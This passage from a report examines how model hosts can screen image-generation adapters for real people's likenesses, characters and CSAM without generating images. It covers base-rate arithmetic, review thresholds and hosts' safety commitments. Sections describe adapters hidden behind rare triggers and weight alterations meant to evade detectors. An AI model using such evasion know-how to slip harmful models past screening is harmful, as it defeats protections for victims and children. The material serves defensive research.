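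With unrelated triggers, the audit was right 94% of the time on the celebrity models and 92% on the cartoon models, compared with 92% on both with ordinary triggers. On the celebrity models, it found all 50 celebrities behind unrelated triggers and 47 of 50 behind ordinary ones, but its false positive rate was 12% rather than 10%. These differences amount to a few audits and could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that unrelated triggers made no difference.

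Yuan and colleagues think the slight improvement is real and attribute it to stronger memorisation, which also helped audits that used plain captions as prompts. Researchers studying backdoors (behaviour that a hidden signal switches on) have noticed the same effect.

The success of plain captions also shows that the test was limited, because the trigger wasn't hiding the celebrity if captions without it could produce her. It would mislead someone who only read the model's page, but a few generated portraits would reveal her. A harder test needs adapters that draw the subject only when the prompt includes the trigger. Yuan and colleagues expect that defending against deliberate evasion would make each audit slower and more expensive.

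### Concepts that appear only with a trigger

Africa and colleagues tested their weight-based method, which looks at the direction of an adapter's strongest effect in each layer, on this harder kind of case. They trained 60 adapters to associate faces of a certain age group with a rare token while keeping the model's other output ordinary. For comparison, they trained another 60 that learned the age groups openly. All the faces were harmless.

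The classifier told adults, youths and children apart perfectly for the open adapters. Its average AUROC for the hidden ones was 0.83, with 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths, which implies about 0.85 for adults. The result for children is encouraging, and it is the most important one for CSAM.

The paper compares these scores with a chance level of 0.33, which makes them look better than they are. A random guess among three age groups would be right a third of the time, but chance for AUROC is 0.5 however many groups there are. When Africa and colleagues shuffled the labels in another experiment, the AUROC was 0.50. The score for youths is only 0.18 above chance. If the 60 adapters were divided equally among the age groups, a rough 95% interval for that score runs from 0.53 to 0.83, so the classifier may have learned very little about youths. The interval for children runs from about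 0.90 to 1.

The classifier also seems to have learned from other hidden adapters made in the same way. A host would more likely have a detector trained on openly labelled adapters, and that detector could do worse on hidden ones.

A classifier using the weights also separated the 60 hidden adapters from the 60 open ones with an AUROC of 1.00. Being classified as hidden doesn't prove bad intent, because Ruiz and colleagues published the same combination of a rare token and prior preservation as a way to draw people's pets. But the combination seems to be uncommon. Among 13,224 real adapters with detailed training records, Africa and colleagues found that 12.4% had a rare trigger and only 22 combined one with prior preservation, which is few enough for a host to look closely at each. The true number is probably higher, since these records come only from uploaders who left them in the file.

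### Several concepts in one adapter

An adapter can learn more than one subject. Yuan and colleagues trained further sets of models on two or three celebrities or cartoon characters each, and the accuracy of their audit hardly changed. It dropped slightly only for models of two celebrities, which was probably chance, since it didn't drop for models of three. An auditor with pictures of one celebrity can apparently detect her even when the model has learned other people too.

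In these models, each subject presumably made up half or a third of the training pictures. Africa and colleagues tested smaller shares by mixing pictures of faces into the training data of adapters for other harmless content. When 5–10% of the pictures were faces, their classifier separated the mixed adapters from those trained without faces with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.88. When half were faces, the AUROC was 1.00.

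A score of 0.80 shows that a small minority of the training pictures leaves a measurable trace, but it isn't good enough for automatic decisions. Given one mixed and one faceless adapter, the classifier would rank them wrongly one time in five. Faces among pictures of other things are also fairly easy to detect. As with the mixtures of adult and child faces, a host that wants to detect small shares should set its threshold using mixed adapters rather than choose the class with the highest score.

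Africa and colleagues also show mathematically that examining several leading directions, not just the strongest, can reveal a weaker subject if it is still among them. Apart from the mixtures, each adapter they tested had one subject. They list merged and repeatedly fine-tuned adapters as untested.

### Altered weights

Someone can also alter a finished adapter's weights without retraining it. To see whether this would fool their detector, Africa and colleagues altered adapters from the age experiment and scored them with a detector trained on unaltered ones. Rescaling the weights, making the changes in all layers equally large, and storing the weights at lower precision barely affected the AUROC, which started at 0.992 and never fell below 0.990. Adding heavy random noise reduced it only to 0.971. The result for rescaling follows from the method's design.

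Suriyakumar and colleagues compared two other methods on real SDXL adapters from Civitai. They trained classifiers to separate ordinary from adult adapters, then tested them on adapters whose weight changes they had rescaled to the same size in every layer. The AUROC of the classifier that used compressed raw weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832. The AUROC of the classifier that used Gaussian probing, which measures the model's internal responses to random noise, rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

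The drop fits their earlier finding that size alone predicts the class well. The margin of error grew from 0.012 to 0.095, so the true drop could be close to zero or as large as 0.18. The small gain for probing is probably noise.

These are fairly simple changes, and a detector that failed on them would be of little use against anyone trying to evade it. More sophisticated changes may work better. Africa and colleagues found two other evasion techniques that were moderately effective and withheld the details. That was sensible, but it makes the weight-based method look more robust in the published results than it is. A host that plans to rely on the method should ask the institute about these weaknesses privately.

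Suriyakumar and colleagues have a similar arrangement for Gaussian probing. They ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it to them first and to publish it only after all current users of the method have received a fix.

### Loading several adapters together

Users often load two or more adapters at once. The software then adds both corrections to the base model's weights:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

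Someone who loads the green teapot's adapter together with one for watercolours can produce a watercolour of the green teapot, even if neither adapter's training data included such a picture. Adapters sometimes interfere with each other, but they work together often enough that people share them partly so that they can be combined.

Combining two permitted adapters can produce unwanted pictures. A host might allow an actress's adapter of her own face and an adapter for adult content. A user who loads both may be able to make sexual pictures of her. Accurate audits of the two files would find her face in one and pornography in the other, but they would miss the combination because it isn't in either file.

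No image-free method solves this problem, whether it compares denoising errors, probes activations or reads weights, because each examines one adapter at a time. A host also cannot check every combination in advance. The 63,288 adapters in Africa and colleagues' survey form nearly a billion pairs that share a family of base models, and users can load more than two adapters at once.

Auditing is easier if an uploader merges two adapters and shares the result as one file, because the host has the sum of the corrections and can audit it like any other adapter. It is also easier if the host generates pictures on its own servers, because it knows which adapters a user has loaded and can check the prompt and the picture. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that Civitai's online generator also uses concept unlearning, which alters a model to remove a particular concept, to prevent CSAM. These protections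 don't apply once a user has downloaded the adapters and loads them on their own computer.

### Combining an adapter with what the base model knows

A second adapter isn't always necessary, because the base model can supply the missing part. Image models can combine features they learned from separate pictures, which Kale and colleagues call concept fusion. This is usually what makes the models useful, since they can produce an image of a green enamel teapot on the moon without being trained on a picture of one.

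Kale and colleagues demonstrated concept fusion with hair colour and glasses. They trained small models from scratch on 4,000 photographs of people with a certain hair colour and no glasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 photographs of people with glasses and a different hair colour. They measured how often the models generated people with both features, which never appeared together in the training photographs.

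In the experiment with blonde hair, increasing the number of photographs with glasses from 750 to 1,000 raised the share of generated pictures showing a blonde person in glasses from about 0.1% to 1.5%. In a second experiment, with black hair, the researchers steered the generation more deliberately towards the combination of black hair and glasses. It appeared in 9% of pictures with only 64 photographs of glasses, and in 27% with 250.

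The two experiments differ in hair colour as well as method, so steering may not explain all of the difference in results. Still, they suggest that what a model draws without steering is a poor guide to what someone could make it draw. They also show that a model can combine two features after training on surprisingly few examples of one of them.

In these experiments, a single model learned both features in the same training run. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested the case more relevant to a host, in which an adapter supplies one feature and the base model supplies the other. The test used Sprigatito, a Pokémon that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have seen in training because the character first appeared in November 2022. The model failed to draw it from its name or from any of 20 descriptions,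 with five attempts at each.

They then trained an adapter on 200 pictures of Sprigatito and prompted for the character wearing glasses. By one researcher's count, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The adapter supplied the character, and the base model could already generate glasses and place them correctly.

The name might have helped, because "gatito" is Spanish for "kitten", so Creţu and colleagues repeated the experiment with its letters shuffled into nonsense. An adapter that changed only the denoising network could still draw the character and place it in a forest, but it didn't reliably add the glasses. When they also fine-tuned the text encoder, 85 of 100 pictures were successful. The ability to combine a new subject with existing concepts can therefore depend on which parts of the model the adapter changes, and an auditor can't infer it from the subject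 alone.

An audit of this adapter would find Sprigatito. It would have no reason to report glasses, since fine-tuning didn't teach the model about them.

### What concept fusion means for CSAM

Creţu and colleagues mainly studied whether developers could prevent CSAM by removing pictures of children from the training data of base models. As a lawful stand-in for CSAM, they used a child wearing glasses, where the glasses represented sexual content. The best automatic filter they could practically run removed about 94% of the pictures of children from one collection and 87% from another. They then trained models from scratch on the filtered collections, and human raters judged the results.

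If each picture has a probability r of showing the combination, the probability of getting it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Creţu and colleagues calculated the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance. It was 12 for the filtered model in the first collection and 9 in the second, which corresponds to success rates of roughly 23% and 30% per picture. Filtering made the combination harder to get, but not hard enough to protect people.

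Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. Creţu and colleagues trained adapters on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, without selecting for glasses. The filtered models then needed at most one more attempt than models trained on the unfiltered collections.

Combined concepts seriously limit what an audit of adapters can do about CSAM. Someone who trains an adapter on ordinary family photographs has not directly specialised it for CSAM, and an auditor would be right to say so. But if the base model can draw sexual content, the two together might still be able to produce illegal pictures. A host can't sensibly refuse every adapter that depicts a child, because nearly all of them are harmless.

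The alternative is to remove sexual content from the base model's training data, so that the model has none to combine with depictions of children. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children instead because sexual content is harder to define and therefore harder to filter. The Sprigatito experiment also suggests that fine-tuning could restore the missing content even after perfect filtering, so they conclude that filtering does not protect open models.

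That conclusion is a little too pessimistic if hosts also audit adapters. When the base model lacks a concept, somebody has to add it through fine-tuning, which an audit can detect. Filtering the base model therefore moves the harmful knowledge out of a model that every user has and into files that a host can inspect. The benefit would be limited on hosts that allow adapters for adult content, because users could still download the missing concept there. Filtering would also do nothing about the open base models that people already have.

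### Photographs supplied by the user

An image editor needs no adapter trained on the person, because it works from the user's photograph and an instruction such as "put her on a beach". The software usually compresses the photograph to a latent and passes it to the denoising network with the prompt. The network can use the face in the photograph at every step, much as an ordinary model uses the words in a prompt.

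The editing model's weights contain a general ability to keep a person recognisable while changing whatever the instruction mentions. The weights stay the same whether the photograph shows a film star or someone's neighbour. The likeness is in the photograph, which the model's host never receives if the user runs the model at home.

Suppose a woman finds that someone has used an image-editing model to make fake nudes of her, and she asks the model's host to audit it. Compared with its base model, the editing model would not show a larger drop in denoising error on her photographs than on a stranger's. The weights would contain no trace of her face, and without a photograph the model would draw somebody else. These results would be correct, because the model has never learned what she looks like, but they would be useless to her, because the model can produce a fake of anyone whose photograph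 the user has.

For an image-editing model, the host should test what the model does to photos of people rather than which people it can depict. One way is to repeat the test that AI Forensics ran on Hugging Face's Spaces with an AI-generated photograph. The host doesn't need to know the victims in advance, so a single result is relevant to everyone.

An image-free audit could in principle do something similar. Clothes removal is a category of content, like pornography, and adapters that fine-tune an editor specifically for it may share a recognisable trace. It is unclear whether the existing detectors would find that trace, because Yuan, Suriyakumar, Africa and their colleagues tested adapters for models that generate pictures from text rather than for editors.

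Kale and colleagues describe research on another approach, image immunisation, which protects a photograph by making changes that people can't see but that cause editing software to fail. This would give people some control over their own pictures without any host's cooperation. So far the protection seems fragile, as even simple processing can remove it. It also can't help with pictures that are already online in their original form. Researchers can't easily check how well it would protect children, because a direct test would mean trying to make the illegal pictures.

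## Turning an audit score into a decision on a platform

Once a host has an audit result, it must decide whether to publish the model, hold it for review or refuse it. That decision depends on how accurate the test is, how common the target concept is among the host's uploads, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When few uploads contain the concept

The image-free audit by Yuan and colleagues had a recall of 93.1% and a false positive rate of 5.17% on real celebrity adapters. The concept was present in half of those audits. Suppose instead that a host receives 10,000 uploads and only 100 contain the concept.

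- Of the host's 100 models with the concept, the audit flags about 93.
- Of the 9,900 models without it, the audit flags 5.17%, or about 512.
- The share of flags that are right is 93 / (93 + 512), or about 15%.

A host that deleted every flagged model would therefore be wrong about 85% of the time. The audit would still be very useful for choosing which models to review, because staff could examine 605 models instead of 10,000 and miss only seven of the 100. The 15% share of correct flags is uncertain because it depends on nine errors in 174 negative cases. A 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 2.7% to 9.5%, so that share could be from 9% to 26%.

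One upload in a hundred is also a generous assumption for a single named person. With the same error rates, the results for 10,000 uploads would be:

| Share of uploads with the concept | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,655 | 259 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 93 | 512 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 517 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 517 | 0.2% |

The first row is close to the case where a woman complains about a particular adapter and has good reason to think it depicts her. If there is a 50% chance that she is right before the audit, a flag raises it to 95% and a clean result lowers it to 7%. The last row is closer to searching every upload for her, where the same audit gives very weak evidence.

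### Checking a list of a thousand names

A host that bans models of real people might want to check every upload against a list of 1,000 celebrities. At a false positive rate of 5.2%, each model would match an average of about 52 people it doesn't depict. If the errors were independent, nearly every model would have between 38 and 66 false matches.

The errors are not independent, because all thousand audits are run on the same adapter and some celebrities have more lookalikes than others. Many of the errors that Yuan and colleagues found involved closely related concepts. An adapter of a young blonde actress might match a hundred other actresses, while one of a bald wrestler might match hardly anyone. If the 5.2% rate held across the list, the average would still be 52 false matches per model, but some uploaders would get far more than others. The average could well be higher, since the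 false positive rate was 10% on the celebrity models that Yuan and colleagues trained themselves, which would mean about 100 false matches.

Computing time is another obstacle. Yuan and colleagues' audit compares a model's denoising errors on the reference pictures with its errors on unrelated ones. Once the host has measured the errors on the unrelated pictures, checking for one concept takes 54 seconds, so checking for 1,000 names takes 15 hours. At 200,000 uploads a month, the host would need more than 4,000 machines running continuously.

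The host would need a false positive rate below 0.1% to average less than one false match per model. Showing that a test meets this standard takes about 3,000 negative audits without an error. These audits are easy to set up, since any celebrity's adapter can be paired with pictures of somebody else. The host could also generate a few portraits, use face recognition to pick the ten closest people on the list, and audit only those, which takes nine minutes. But the ten closest people are the ones the audit is most likely to confuse, and the portraits help only if the adapter's subject appears in them.

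A category screen, such as one for pornography, avoids the multiplication because it runs once per upload, however many people the host wants to protect. Uploads that fit a category are also more common than uploads depicting any one individual. Of the FLUX adapters uploaded to Civitai in December 2024 that Hawkins and colleagues labelled, 44% depicted real people. If a screen for "any real person" had the same error rates as the celebrity audit, about 93% of its flags on those adapters would have been correct. Nobody seems to have tested such a screen on real uploads, and the share depicting real people has presumably fallen since Civitai banned such models.

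CSAM adapters are rare. If one upload in 10,000 were a CSAM adapter, a screen that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would produce about 200 false flags for each correct one.

### Where to set the threshold

Whether 200 false flags are too many depends on what the host does with them. Let m be the harm of publishing a banned model and c the harm of holding a permitted one for review. Holding a model is worthwhile if the probability p that it is banned satisfies

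p > c / (c + m)

Suppose a host thinks that publishing an unauthorised adapter of a cartoon character is five times as bad as delaying a fan's harmless adapter for a day. It should then hold a model only if p is above 1/6, or about 17%. If one upload in 1,000 depicted the character and the audit had the same error rates as on celebrities, only about 2% of the models it flagged would depict the character. That is below the threshold, so the host should publish the flagged models and wait for the studio to complain.

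For CSAM, the host might consider a miss 10,000 times as bad as a day's delay. The threshold is then about 0.01%, so a flag that is right one time in 200 (0.5%) is easily enough to hold a model. The numbers 5 and 10,000 are invented, and a host would have to choose and justify its own. Suriyakumar and colleagues give a similar example of a platform that tolerates some adult content but nothing involving minors.

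The threshold for holding a model should be much lower than the threshold for punishing its uploader. A false accusation of making CSAM can ruin someone's life, so c is very large if the host bans the account and reports its suspicion to the police. A score that is right one time in 200 can't justify those steps without other evidence. Kale and colleagues note that US law requires AI providers to report and retain CSAM. A host should find out in advance whether a suspicious adapter with no image attached triggers these duties.

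As a platform lowers its threshold, each additional case also takes more reviews to find. Yuan and colleagues' audit relies on an outlier detector, a program that decides whether a model's errors on the reference pictures are unusual. When they replaced it with one that flagged more models, the new one caught 49 of 50 celebrities instead of 47, but raised nine false flags instead of five. At those rates, 10,000 uploads with 100 positives would produce four more correct flags and 792 more false ones, or about 200 extra reviews for each extra celebrity found.

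### A staged procedure

The evidence on the separate tests suggests the procedure below. It is an inference, and nobody has published a trial of the whole sequence.

1. The host compares the file's hash with lists of known models and reads the page, file name and header. It blocks verified matches and sends suspicious text to a reviewer. A harmless description never clears a model.
2. It runs a cheap screen of the weights on everything else. The threshold should be low, since most models that pass will get no further check.
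3. It runs a slower test on the models that the screen flags. This could be Gaussian probing for a banned category, or a comparison of denoising errors if there is reason to suspect a particular person or character.
4. A person reviews what remains. For most concepts, the reviewer can generate pictures with and without the adapter. For suspected CSAM, nobody generates anything. The reviewer considers the text, the scores and the uploader's other models, and the host refuses the upload or refers it to an authorised organisation.
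5. The host tells the uploader which rule the model appears to break. The uploader can appeal to a different reviewer and supply evidence, such as proof of consent.

A second test can make flags far more reliable. Suppose it confirms 90% of the 93 correct flags in the earlier example but only 5% of the 512 false ones. That leaves about 84 correct flags and 26 false ones, so roughly three quarters of the remaining flags are correct. The second test adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as confusing an actress with her sister.

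Each stage also misses some banned models. If three successive stages each forward 95% of the banned models they receive, only 86% reach the end. The host won't notice these losses by inspecting a random sample of published models, because banned models are too rare among them. In the example with 10,000 uploads, seven of the 9,395 unflagged models contain the concept, so a sample of 500 would probably include none. The host would learn more by training lawful test adapters, submitting them like ordinary uploads, and counting how many get through.

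### What hosts have promised

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology, launched child-safety commitments called Safety by Design. Thorn (2025) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Hugging Face is not among them.

Signatories commit to assessing their own models for the ability to generate CSAM before hosting them. For third-party models, they commit only to minimising the hosting of models that generate it and to having clear rules against them. Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, nevertheless count the lack of an assessment before hosting as a gap in Civitai's performance.

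Their report covers the year to April 2025 and relies on what the companies told Thorn, which did not verify it. Civitai said that it:

- used software to look for signs of minors in each model's metadata, tags, file names and sample images, alongside human moderators;
- removed models after verified user reports and added their hashes to a list that blocks further uploads;
- searched its existing collection every day for models on that list;
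- had removed 258 models optimised for CSAM and blocked 380 attempts to upload one since joining the commitments.

The last figure is puzzling because Civitai had already reported more than 400 blocked attempts in October 2024, and a running total can't fall. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the company changed how it counts.

A more serious weakness of Civitai's reporting process is that anyone who reports a model has to provide evidence that it generated the offending content. That may be reasonable for a cartoon character, but users can't legally produce that evidence for CSAM.

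Civitai had not yet begun assessing either new models or the ones it already hosted for their ability to generate CSAM. It acknowledged that the lack of formal testing could delay detection, and said this was partly because it lacked automated technology. It had looked into running models on a dedicated cluster with fixed prompts and checking the images with software, and hoped to launch a trial version in 2025. Such a system could miss concepts that appear only with an unknown trigger, and using it to test for CSAM would risk generating illegal images.

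Lack of technology is a weaker excuse for not screening adapters now that published methods can do it without generating images. The excuse is still partly valid, because a host would need an authorised organisation to train a classifier on its behalf, or to take one built from harmless stand-ins and test it on real cases.

Invoke, which sells image-generation software, blocks models on a hashlist that Thorn maintains. It reported that nobody had tried to upload one of them to its online service. People with such models may avoid a commercial service that monitors prompts, so this is weak evidence of how well the list would work on a large public host.

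### Whether any host runs image-free audits

No host appears to have said publicly that it runs an image-free audit on uploads. Suriyakumar and colleagues mention current users of Gaussian probing in their policy on reporting weaknesses but don't name them, so a host may be using it privately. Thorn's first-year summary, *Safety by Design* (October 2025), concluded that model hosts were not consistently evaluating uploads before hosting them. In 2026, Kale and colleagues still described the industry's approach as primarily reactive and listed automated model assessment as an open problem.

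They also write that Hugging Face generally prohibits models that can generate CSAM, but that enforcement varies. The company's objection to filtering prompts and outputs doesn't apply to a test of the weights, which needs neither prompts nor outputs. Hugging Face already scans uploaded files for malware and could add such a test at that step.

More hosts may soon face a common standard. In September 2025, an IEEE working group voted to send a draft of recommended practices, based on Safety by Design, to a ballot. Following them would be voluntary, but regulators and business customers could ask whether a host does.

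### Mistakes, secrecy and cost

**Wrongful removal.** Even a good screen will stop many harmless models and annoy their makers. Holding a model for a day does much less damage than deleting it, if a person reviews it within that day. At five minutes each, the 605 flags in the earlier example would take about 50 hours to review. A host with 200,000 uploads a month would need about six full-time reviewers for that one check. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to give reasons when they remove content, and larger platforms must offer an appeal that isn't decided by software alone.

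Some hosts may prefer not to audit models, because knowing about illegal content can make them liable for it. Under the same act, a host doesn't lose its protection merely because it checks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith, but ignoring a clear result would be much riskier.

Uploaders can't easily challenge a secret list of people whom models may not depict. A politician could have herself added to block satire, for example. But publishing the list would reveal which private individuals had complained about sexual deepfakes, and would help people find such models. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules for adding names and the number of refusals, and have an outside body inspect the list. An uploader whose model matches a private person would learn only that it seems to depict someone without documented consent.

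The host should also limit repeated attempts, for example by counting refusals against an account. If an uploader submits ten different versions of a celebrity adapter and the audit has a 7% chance of missing each one, there is about an even chance that at least one gets through.

**Who chooses the concepts.** A film studio can supply reference pictures of every character it owns and employ people to follow up. A student whose classmate has trained an adapter on photos of her may not know that audits exist. If hosts accept requests on equal terms, commercial characters will probably make up most of the audit list. I would put complaints from people about their own likeness ahead of studio requests, because their loss of privacy can't be undone, whereas a studio can recover money later.

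Payment companies also influence what platforms allow. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited pressure from payment processors as well as new laws when it banned models of real people. These companies have no obvious expertise in deciding which pictures people should be able to make, and users can't appeal to them.

**Consent.** An audit score can't show whether the person depicted agreed. In its notice of the ban, Civitai said it was working with industry partners on standards for verifying consent, which might allow it to bring some of these models back. Consent is easiest to verify when someone uploads an adapter of her own face. She could record a short live video for the host to compare with portraits the adapter generates. For other people's faces, the host would need a signed document and a way to contact the signer. Even genuine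 consent may cover only some uses, and the host can't enforce those limits after a download.

Civitai told Thorn that moderation tools took up about a quarter of its development time and nearly 20% of its payroll costs. A small host has enough computing power to run a weight screen, which takes milliseconds per adapter, but probably not enough staff time to build detectors for every base model and keep them up to date.

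Kale and colleagues recommend that hosts agree on common policies for finding and removing harmful models. A shared screening service would be a natural extension. A small host could compute the summary of an adapter's weights itself and send only those numbers to an organisation that runs the classifier. This would also keep the classifier away from people who want to practise evading it.

A shared hashlist would also help with models that move between hosts. After the Civitai ban, according to 404 Media, users passed around a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches, and a shared list would have stopped the unaltered copies. But a mistake on the list could shut a harmless model out of every large host at once. Each host should therefore treat another host's refusal as a reason to review a model, and block it automatically only when a trusted organisation has verified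 what it is.
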